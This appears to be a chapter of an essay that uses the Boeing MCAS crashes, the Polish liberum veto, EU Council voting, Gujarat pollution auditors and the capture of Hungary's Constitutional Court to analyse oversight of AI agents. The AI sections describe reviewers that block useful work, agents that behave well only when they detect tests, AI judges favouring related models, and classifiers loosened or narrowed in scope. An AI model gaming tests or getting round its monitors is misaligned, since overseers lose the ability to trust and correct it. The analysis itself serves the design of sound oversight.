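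The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one on any given flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave falsely high readings. MCAS pushed the nose down, and when the pilots corrected this, it pushed again. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same false sensor reading. They switched off the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. So the aircraft could still be flown despite the false reading, and a component that could only warn the pilots would have left them in control.

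A veto might not have been safe either, because an aircraft in flight has no safe fallback. Near the ground, a component that refused every command to raise the nose could also cause a crash. A coding agent, by contrast, can usually stop and wait for its user.

Base rates matter here too, because airliners very rarely fly at the angles MCAS was meant to correct, so even an uncommon sensor fault could account for a large share of its activations. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and weakly enough that the pilots can always counter it with the control column. US regulators allowed the aircraft to fly passengers again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground.

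## Gridlock in legislatures

Parliaments have a much longer record than AI systems of making decisions that require several actors to agree. Veto player theory predicts that the further apart the parties in a government are, the fewer significant laws it will pass. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested this on laws and government decrees about working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. The laws and decrees came from an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labour law.

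Tsebelis counted every party in government as a veto player. He measured how divided a government was by the distance between its two furthest-apart parties on a left-right scale, based mainly on experts' placements of the parties. Under the absorption rule, parties between those two make no difference on a single scale. More divided governments passed fewer of the 75 laws in the study. Governments that lasted longer, or differed more from their predecessors, passed more.

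The effect was small. Ganghof (2003) notes in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that the most divided government passed, on average, only about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The result also loses statistical significance without four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom.

### A larger test

Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, collected about 5,600 reforms in social, labour, economic and tax policy from 13 countries over 20 years. They found most of them in reports that the Economist Intelligence Unit writes for businesses and governments. They took the parties' positions from election manifestos and again measured the distance between the two parties furthest apart in each government.

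They also grouped governments by their votes in the legislature. The parties in a *minimal winning* cabinet have a majority but lose it if any of them leaves. An *oversized* cabinet can lose a party and keep its majority, while a *minority* cabinet needs votes from parties outside it. The average government introduced 17.7 reforms a year.

| Type of cabinet | Change in yearly reforms per extra unit of distance | 95% interval |
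|---|---|---|
| All types together | −0.33 | −1.38 to 0.73 |
| Minimal winning | −1.74 | −2.69 to −0.80 |
| Oversized or minority | +0.48 | −0.71 to 1.67 |

Across all cabinets, division had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. In minimal winning cabinets, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year in the most united to 14 in the most divided. The theory's prediction therefore held only where each governing party could stop a law and no other party's votes were needed. By the same logic, a designer who wants to know how restrictive an AI system is should count the components that can actually stop an action, which may not be the ones labelled as reviewers.

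Reforms also depended on the demand for change. Governments introduced about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank, and more when they differed sharply from their predecessors. Both results fit veto player theory, in which the winset (the set of policies that all veto players prefer to the status quo) grows as the status quo gets worse for them.

Other tests have produced mixed results. *Constraining Ministerial Power* finds that veto players limited ministers' ability to pursue their parties' aims in labour market policy in 20 industrial democracies. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of Irish bills that found only a marginal effect of division, and a study of the ratification of international labour conventions that found no effect.

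### Who counts as a veto player

Tsebelis counts all governing parties as veto players, even those not needed for a majority, because ignoring a partner is politically damaging. He does not count opposition parties, even under a minority government, because such governments usually sit in the centre and can choose which side to turn to for votes. Ganghof regards both rules as open to dispute, and warns that researchers who choose the veto players case by case can explain almost anything. For example, Britain's powerful single-party government made significant concessions on pension reform, although no other party could veto its plans. One study still attributed the concessions to veto players by splitting the British executive into several players.

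Preferences are equally hard to identify, because actors can agree on a goal and disagree about how to reach it. German parties choose the judges of the Constitutional Court, so the theory would normally treat the court as absorbed. Parties and judges both accept the principle that the state should tax different kinds of income equally, but parties weigh it against budgets, elections and efficiency, and nearly always favour unequal taxes. The judges do not face those pressures, so the court became a crucial veto player in tax policy. An AI agent and a reviewer trained on the same values could diverge similarly if the agent's reward depended on finishing the task and the reviewer's did not.

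Two actors with the same veto and the same ideal point may also use it differently. An opposition party may reject a law that it prefers to the status quo because the government would get the credit. Ganghof describes this with a *sacrifice ratio*, which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that an actor will accept in a new policy, divided by the status quo's distance from that point. In the server example, the restraining part's ideal point was 2 and the status quo was 0. With a ratio of 1, as Tsebelis assumes, the restraining part accepts anything up to 4. With a ratio of 0.6, it accepts only outcomes within 1.2 units of its ideal point, which lowers the limit to 3.2. In *Equilibrium Veto Players*, Ganghof and Eppner (2016) likewise argue from 21 democracies that institutions with equal formal veto power differ systematically in how much they restrict governments.

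The number of opportunities to block a reform can therefore be a poor guide to whether it passes. In the 2000s, Slovakia's government passed radical market reforms of health care fairly smoothly, while similar reforms failed in Hungary, even though the Slovak opposition had more opportunities to use a veto. *Veto Points Revisited* attributes the difference to how firmly established the party system was, which affected the opposition's ability to use those opportunities.

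Most fundamentally, Ganghof doubts whether any such test could refute the theory. If the labour law study had found no effect, Tsebelis could have blamed the crude measure of preferences. The 2017 study illustrates the problem, because the theory failed in its pure form but held for one type of cabinet. But the distinction between cabinet types follows from parliamentary arithmetic, and other scholars had proposed it before the test, so it was not an arbitrary way to save the theory.

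### Vetoes that governments did not use

Actors who have a veto and seem to have a reason to use it often don't. König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, examined 48 proposals that the European Commission made to the Council, where the governments of the member states vote. Experts had estimated what each of the 15 governments wanted on each proposal and how much it cared. From these estimates, they predicted 176 votes against the proposals. The Council's minutes record 14 votes against, out of 719 votes in total.

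All 14 refusals came under qualified majority voting, where a single refusal usually doesn't change the outcome. Under unanimity rules, which gave each government a veto, the model predicted 47 refusals in 239 votes, but none occurred.

One explanation is that the Commission chooses its proposals carefully. Where the experts could identify both a government's position and the status quo, about 64% of the positions favoured more European integration and about 8% favoured less. A proposer that drops plans it expects to fail will face few refusals, because the prospect of a veto stops those plans before a vote. But many of these proposals were contested, so careful selection cannot fully explain the result.

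The governments could also have exchanged support across proposals, which political scientists call *logrolling*. Suppose one proposal is worth 5 to France and −2 to Spain, while another is worth −2 to France and 5 to Spain. If the governments judge the proposals separately, each vetoes one and nothing passes. If they support both, each gains 3.

König and Junge ran a simulation to test whether such exchanges could explain the missing vetoes. It linked each proposal with up to nine others, either from the same policy area or from the same period. Predicted agreement rose quickly after only a few links. It was highest for general affairs and for economic and financial affairs, which matched the actual votes. The model predicted the least agreement for justice and home affairs, which had only two proposals, but no such conflict appeared in the votes.

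The simulation shows that exchanges would have been worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether governments made them. A consensus norm could also have discouraged governments from refusing, although König and Junge doubt that a norm alone would produce different voting patterns under different rules.

Exchanging support in a legislature is like contracting between parts of an AI system, and it carries the same risk of harming those who hold no veto. The exchange breaks gridlock for the veto holders, but consumers, who have no vote in the Council, would be harmed twice if both proposals in the example raised prices. Whoever monitors a restraining part therefore cannot tell from a high approval rate whether the proposals were good, the proposer anticipated refusals, or the two parts traded support.

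### How one deputy came to stop a parliament

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, is the classic case of gridlock. It consisted of the king, a senate, and a chamber of deputies elected by nobles in local assemblies. Under the *liberum veto* (Latin for "free veto"), any deputy's objection could end the session and void every law it had already passed.

The rule grew out of a milder custom. Zielińska explains in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, a history of the veto's rise to importance, that the early 16th-century Sejm aimed for consensus but did not strictly require it. Deputies who remained unconvinced often kept silent so that a law could pass. But many carried instructions from their local assemblies that could forbid them to agree to particular measures.

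The system worked for a long time. Czapliński (1970), in *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research*, counts 69 sessions between 1572 and 1652, of which only 11 passed no laws. In theory, all the laws of a session stood or fell together, but the Sejm of 1611 crossed out the measures that someone opposed and kept the other 140.

A veto causes more gridlock when it can void a whole session's laws instead of a single law. Suppose a session considers 140 laws, and each has an independent 1% chance of meeting an objection. If an objection removes only that law, the session loses 1.4 laws on average. If a single objection voids everything, the chance that the session passes anything is 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 24%. Similarly, a reviewer that can cancel an AI agent's whole project over one doubtful step would cause gridlock much more often than one that can cancel only the step, even with the same error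 rate.

In March 1652, a deputy named Władysław Siciński objected to extending the session beyond its legal limit and left. According to an account in Teologia Polityczna, the other deputies did not notice at once. The marshal, who chaired the chamber, then suspended business, hoping Siciński would return and withdraw his objection. Searchers could not find him, and after almost two days the marshal closed the session with no laws passed.

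The precedent gradually became normal. In 1669, a deputy's veto ended a session before its scheduled end, and in 1688 a session collapsed before it elected a marshal. Zielińska gives the following counts.

| King | Sessions | Broken sessions | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigismund III (1587–1632) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Władysław IV (1632–1648) | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| John Casimir (1648–1668) | 20 | 7 | 35% |
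| Michael (1669–1673) | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| John III (1674–1696) | 12 | 6 | 50% |

Czapliński counts five broken sessions under Sigismund III rather than six, which does not affect the trend. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws. Between 1573 and 1763, about 53 of some 150 sessions passed nothing. Single deputies ended about 32 of those with the liberum veto, and the rest failed for other reasons.

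### What the veto protected

The nobles had reason to keep the veto. The king could hand out estates, honorary offices and money, and Czapliński concludes from the records of about twenty sessions that this was probably always enough to win a majority. Under majority rule, he could therefore have imposed laws that took away the nobles' freedoms. With the veto in place, he would have had to buy every deputy, which was much harder.

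Their distrust had some basis. Sigismund III conspired with Austria over the Polish throne, and when he later called openly for an end to unanimity, nobles rebelled. After 1652, they accepted that a lone objector might be the only deputy the king had failed to bribe. According to Lewandowska-Malec (2025), the nobles saw the veto as the most powerful guarantee of freedom of speech.

The king's own power to refuse sometimes protected people who had no vote. In 1634, the deputies, who were all nobles, wanted to tax townspeople. Władysław IV refused and forced through a general tax that was much lighter for the townspeople.

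Gridlock can also be useful because it makes rules predictable. Tsebelis notes that economists often want a government to be able to promise credibly that it will not change the rules after people have invested. Such promises are easier to keep when the government needs the consent of several others to change the rules.

By the 18th century, however, the status quo that the veto preserved was becoming dangerous. The Commonwealth had lacked a real army since 1717, while Russia and Prussia were strong. Blocking reform kept the laws the same while the country became less safe. Similarly, if a reviewer blocks every software update, the unchanged software becomes less secure as attackers find new flaws.

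### Buying a single refusal

The veto made it expensive to bribe deputies into passing a bad law, but it also meant that a single deputy could block a good one. The magnates, the richest landowners, were the first to take advantage of this. They competed with the king and with one another, and a strong Sejm might favour the king or a rival faction, so they had deputies who depended on them break up sessions. They also secretly dictated some of the local assemblies' instructions, which told deputies to insist on a demand even if this destroyed the session.

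Deputies could also use a veto to extract concessions. Kwaśniewska (2025), in *Sejm 1646 roku*, finds that deputies with powerful backers halted the chamber's business, and that the others could restart it only by agreeing to their demands.

After Russia defeated Sweden at Poltava in 1709, the Commonwealth became dependent on Russia. Russia and its ally Prussia then protected the veto to prevent reforms that would strengthen the Commonwealth. They bribed deputies, encouraged the nobles' suspicion of the king and kept the magnates' factions quarrelling.

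A bribe was such a good investment because one veto could block a law, and a large chamber can be likely to contain a deputy who will sell one even if few would. Suppose a chamber has 150 deputies, and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to sell a veto. The chance that at least one will sell is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. Giving everyone a veto does protect against bribes to pass a law, since someone who wanted to buy a law that nobody supported would need all 150 deputies instead of the 76 needed under majority rule.

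The same holds for a panel of AI reviewers that can each block an action. Suppose an attacker can fool any one of five reviewers 5% of the time, independently of the others. The attacker would get a harmful action past all five about once in three million attempts, but could block a useful security update about 23% of the time by making at least one reviewer mistake it for an attack. Veto player theory does not predict this, because it assumes players refuse only what is worse for them than the status quo.

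Deputies did not have to justify a veto on legal or public-interest grounds, so nobody could reliably tell a bought veto from an honest one. Requiring evidence that others can check, as Tirole's model suggests for a supervisor's reports, would make a false refusal harder to sell. However, an honest reviewer with a well-founded suspicion but no proof could no longer stop anything.

### Ways around a blocked body

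Veto player theory usually takes the set of veto players as given. But people who cannot get a decision from one body often turn to another, or change the rules so they no longer need everyone's consent. Tsebelis recognizes part of this. He notes that when a system cannot produce change, its government or regime may fall, or judges and officials may make the rules instead. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, local assemblies met more often as the Sejm failed, and provincial assemblies and magnates took over much of the government.

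Presidents in some countries can bypass a divided legislature by decree. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga (2009), in *Veto players in presidential regimes*, simulated this on a grid of 2,500 possible policies. A president with strong decree powers becomes a *decisive player*, whose approval is enough to change policy, rather than just a veto player. The simulation suggests that decree power is a critical influence on policy stability, whereas the number of parties has mixed effects.

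In the server example, no change can pass from a status quo of 5, because 5 lies between the two parts' ideal points of 2 and 10. If the goal-pursuing part gains an emergency power to act alone, it can move to 10. Users who switch off permission checks give a coding agent much the same power. A designer who adds vetoes also has to consider what people will do when the vetoes block something they want.

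The Poles got around the veto mainly by forming a *confederation*, an association of nobles that decided by majority. A Sejm that met under the rules of a confederation was not subject to the liberum veto. In the 1740s, political leaders planned to use such a session to abolish the veto, but the Commonwealth's neighbours threatened war. Reforms between 1764 and 1766 introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters, but in 1768 the Sejm confirmed the veto for other matters under foreign pressure.

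A confederated Sejm adopted the constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished the liberum veto and established majority rule. In 1793, another confederated Sejm met at Grodno under pressure from Russia and Prussia. It undid the constitution and approved the two powers' seizure of much of the country. Confederation had let reformers get past bought vetoes, but it also removed the veto that a single honest deputy could have used to stop the Grodno session. Two years later, the neighbouring powers divided what was left of the Commonwealth.

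## Capture of auditors, regulators and courts

Whoever captures an auditor, a regulator or a court can expect favourable decisions year after year, often without bribing anyone, whereas a magnate who bought a deputy's veto in the Polish Sejm got a single refusal. Capture is also harder to notice than gridlock, because the captured body still exists and occasionally refuses something.

### Stigler's account of regulation

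The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. This challenged the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. The article became the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

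In this account, an industry often wants protection from rivals more than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, whereas a limit on entry keeps them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. By Stigler's figures, import quotas on oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each of some 200 million people. That was hardly enough to make studying oil policy worthwhile. The oil companies were few and had much to gain. A small group of producers can organize more easily than millions of consumers (ProMarket, 2021), and can reward politicians with lobbying, campaign money and jobs after they leave office.

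Stigler tested the idea on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mostly over short distances, so railroads had more reason to want strict limits where rail hauls were short. Across 48 states, each additional 100 miles in the average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore compete with trains.

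The same data show that the railroads did not fully control the regulators. Limits were also higher where farmers had more trucks and where the roads were better. The three factors together explained half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A later ProMarket essay praises the article but lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

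### Routes to capture

Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews the theories that followed. The simplest route to capture is payment, as in Tirole's model of a supervisor whom the agent can pay to stay silent. A regulator may also go easy on an industry in the hope of a job there later, which economists call the revolving door. Or the industry may control the information the regulator relies on. Dal Bó also examines evidence that how regulators are selected affects their decisions, which makes appointment another route.

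The evidence for capture is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. David Moss and Daniel Carpenter, who edited a volume on preventing capture, conclude that the older, more extreme diagnoses no longer have compelling evidence and that capture varies in degree. Wallach, reviewing the volume, reports their complaint that most people who allege capture do not try to establish a well-specified causal claim.

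Capture is hard to establish because a lenient decision can have innocent causes. The regulator may lack staff, or the case may merit leniency. To show capture, a researcher needs to know what an honest decision would have been, and preferably what happens when the incentives change. A field experiment in India provided both kinds of evidence.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Before the experiment reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

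Under the rules, auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But a plant could switch to a more lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency was worth money. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, so auditors probably did not take some of the measurements they reported.

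Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for half of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose the 233 plants at random and left the other 240 under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, whatever the report contained.
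- Engineering colleges that did not audit these plants made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors closest to the re-checks got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. These checks allowed a direct comparison of the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

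| | Old rules | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, by the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, by the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. If auditors rarely reported violations that had not occurred, the share of violations they missed fell from about 65% to 14%.

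The false reports also clustered just below the limit. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors under the old rules placed 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the re-checks, only 19% fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Under the reform, 39% of reported readings still fell in that range, compared with 14% of re-checks, so the practice had not ended.

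Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant in the reform group than at a plant that paid it directly. So the reform did not succeed just by attracting more honest firms. The firms also had the skill to measure pollution, since they did so when the incentives changed.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reform group had also cut their average pollution, mostly in water, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

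The regulator's use of threats explains why pollution fell while compliance hardly changed. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, because only they had much to fear from an honest report. An accurate reviewer therefore prevents harm only to the extent that someone acts on its findings.

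### Which part of the reform worked?

Every plant in the reform group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of its parts, though there is weaker evidence on two of them. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution in the reform group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend, with no such jump in the other group. This suggests that accuracy pay mattered, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately, even at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they now thought a re-check possible there.

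Higher pay alone probably did little. A firm that worked under both sets of rules had the extra income whichever set it was working under, but it reported honestly mainly where the new rules applied.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If the plant still chose its auditor, the auditor would weigh the risk of a re-check against the business that a reputation for leniency brings. If nobody re-checked the readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a side payment from the plant. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old fee, it would not have covered the cost of measuring. The argument is plausible, but a designer who copies only one part of the reform cannot cite the experiment as evidence that this part will work alone.

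### Hungary's Constitutional Court

The Gujarat auditors had money at stake, but a court can lose its independence even if no judge gains financially. Hungary's Constitutional Court is a well-documented example. Hungary founded it during the transition from communism in 1989–90, and in its first decade it was among the most active courts in Europe at striking down laws. In 2010, the party Fidesz and its smaller ally won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. *Court-Packing Accomplished* (Szente, 2023) traces what they did with that majority.

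Hungary's governing party first changed how judges were appointed. Electing a judge required a two-thirds vote in parliament, and nominating one had required the government and the opposition to agree. The new rule gave parties seats on the nominating committee in proportion to their seats in parliament, so a governing party with two-thirds of parliament could both nominate and elect judges alone (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2015).

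Parliament then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. This raised the majority from six judges to eight, but four of those could come from the new seats, so the government needed only four of the old judges.

Third, parliament removed most laws on public finance from the court's jurisdiction. It also abolished the right of any citizen to challenge a law in the abstract, leaving that power to the government, a quarter of the members of parliament and a few senior officials. In exchange, people could bring more complaints about judgments in their own cases. Spuller regards this as a real gain for individual rights, but it also shifted the court's work from checking parliament to checking other courts.

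The court resisted at first. Some of its judges had taken office under the old consensus rule, and it struck down a 98% retroactive tax on large severance payments, a law that let authorities punish homeless people for living in public spaces, and parts of a law that had stripped more than 300 religious groups of church status. In 2013, parliament wrote most of the provisions the court had struck down into the constitution. It also repealed all the court's rulings from before 2012, when a new constitution took effect.

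At first the court still resisted, so the government got around it by narrowing its jurisdiction and amending the constitution. The government needed these methods less as the older judges left, and by 2016 the governing parties had nominated every member of the court.

### How a captured court behaves

The court kept striking down some laws, and Szente describes several techniques that let it appear independent while the government got what it wanted.

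One was delay. In 2017, Hungary's parliament passed a law that made it nearly impossible for the Central European University to operate in the country. The court set up a working group, which it had never done before, and later suspended the case to wait for a European court's ruling. By the time it closed the case on a technicality in 2021, the university had moved to Vienna.

The Constitutional Court also annulled one law too late to help the judges it affected. The law lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62 and forced 274 of them out in 2012. The court ordered neither reinstatement nor compensation, and no other body brought the judges back.

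The court could also give the government something that parliament had refused. In 2016, the government, which had temporarily lost its two-thirds majority, failed to pass an amendment against the European Union's plan for distributing asylum seekers. The court then declared that it could review EU law to protect Hungary's "constitutional identity", a concept new to Hungarian law. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, a court with the same preferences as the government adds no restraint. The Hungarian court reduced restraint by helping the government get around a veto that still existed.

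Attempts to measure the bias are less convincing. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee found that 10 of 13 rulings favoured the government, and that some judges sided with it every time. But 13 is a small number, and an independent court would also uphold many laws. In an earlier study of 2010 to 2014, Szente found that judges voted fairly consistently with the side that had nominated them, whether left or right. This suggests that the old court owed its independence partly to a balance of partisans, which the consensus rule maintained. The new nomination rule removed that balance, and this did not require corrupting any judge.

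Szente proposes three conditions for calling a court captured. One political force must be able to shape the court's membership alone, the changes in membership must lack a legal or professional justification, and the court's new rulings must favour that force in politically important cases. Under the last condition, a court can still count as captured if it rules against the government in minor cases.

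### The next government uses the same powers

In July 2026, a parliament led by a different party, Tisza, amended the constitution again. Kovács (2026), in *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*, reports that the amendment restored the court's age limit of 70, ending the terms of its president and three other judges on 1 September. It also shortened future terms from 12 years to nine and let the judges elect their own president again. Another rule, barring anyone who can no longer stand for parliament, had already removed a former Fidesz politician.

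Parliament elected a replacement for that judge by 138 votes to 6 (Népszava, *Sonnevend Pált megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság tagjának*, 2026). In September it elected five more judges by 137 to 6 (infoGyőr, 2026). All six were Tisza's candidates. Sereg (2026) observes in *Alkotmánybíró-választások után* that the old way of choosing judges had survived and that the opposition had no part in it.

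In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, Jaraczewski (2026) calls the removal of the old judges perilous but necessary. Leaving them in place would have preserved the capture, but removing them required the same kind of power that had produced it. The new judges may prove independent, but the rules still allow a large majority to choose them alone.

### The same routes in a divided AI system

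Each of these routes has a counterpart in an AI system with a goal-pursuing part and a restraining part.

| Route | Human example | Who holds the equivalent power over an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Plants paid their own auditors | Whoever measures the restraining part's success and rewards it in training |
| Careers | Officials hope for jobs in the industry | Managers who decide the promotions of the staff who tune it |
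| Information | Regulators rely on the industry's data | Whoever supplies the facts for its verdicts, often the agent |
| Appointment | The governing party chose the judges | Whoever trains, selects and updates the restraining part |
| Jurisdiction | Parliament exempted laws on public finance | Whoever decides which actions it reviews |

The comparison seems to fail on the first two rows, because a classifier has no income or career. An AI reviewer can favour a related model without anyone paying it, as some of the experiments on AI judges found. Pay and careers still matter because the people who build the classifier have bosses, bonuses and customers.

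Suppose a company judges its product team by how seldom the classifier interrupts users. In the example based on auto mode's error rates, the classifier blocked 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones out of 100,000. The team then releases a looser version that blocks 60 dangerous actions and 200 harmless ones. Interruptions fall 46%, from 483 to 260, and users are pleased, but the share of dangerous actions the classifier misses rises from 17% to 40%.

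The team faces lopsided pressure, much as Stigler described. A user whose work stops notices immediately and can complain. When the classifier wrongly approves an action, the harm may fall on someone else, such as a customer whose data leaks, who may never learn that a classifier approved the action. So even a well-meaning team will hear far more about false blocks than about misses.

Oversight can become more lenient without anyone intending it. In Gujarat, plants could choose lenient auditors, so strict auditors lost business. A developer also selects for leniency if it trains five versions of a classifier and releases the one that interrupts least often, even though the classifiers have no incentive to be chosen.

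Anthropic reported large cuts in how often its biology and cybersecurity safeguards intervened, but a better classifier would also produce such cuts, so they do not prove capture. Szente's conditions suggest checking for updates that one interested team can make alone, that accuracy does not justify, and that make the classifier more permissive where the company gains most from permission. A company could rule this out by publishing the classifier's miss rate on the same set of dangerous actions before and after each update.

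Such a test would still not detect a change in jurisdiction. If a developer exempts a type of command from review, the classifier's miss rate on the remaining actions may stay the same or even improve. The published miss rate would reveal the narrower jurisdiction only if it also counted dangerous actions that never reach the classifier, as the independent test of Claude Code on ambiguous tasks did.

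Even an accurate audit can mislead if the audited party knows when it will happen. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits and could run their filters on those days, but the re-checks were unannounced. An AI agent that can tell when it is being tested could likewise behave well only during tests. Random checks during ordinary work give it less warning.

### Re-checking the checker

In some ways, capture should be easier to detect in an AI system than in a court. A developer that keeps the old version of a classifier can run it and the new version on the same cases and compare the results, which nobody can do with the Hungarian court of 2009 and that of 2019. A classifier with fixed weights and no memory between reviews also cannot become more lenient through repeated contact with the agent, so its standards change mainly when someone updates it, changes its instructions or alters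 its inputs.

Copying Gujarat's re-checks directly would be less effective, because dangerous actions are much rarer than pollution violations. More than 40% of readings under the old rules broke the limit, so even a small sample exposed a dishonest auditor. With the looser classifier in the example, re-checking a random 20% of approved actions would mean examining nearly 20,000 to find about eight dangerous ones. Planting actions already known to be dangerous takes far less work, although planted actions may be easier to recognize than real ones.

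The re-checkers also need protection from capture. Duflo and colleagues followed their reform for only two years, and they acknowledge that the colleges that did the re-checking might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. For AI systems, the closest equivalent of the reform would be for someone other than the developer to assign the evaluator, a common fund to pay it at a fixed rate, and a third party to check a sample of its results. An outside evaluator that the developer chooses and pays is in the same position as the Gujarat auditors before the experiment.
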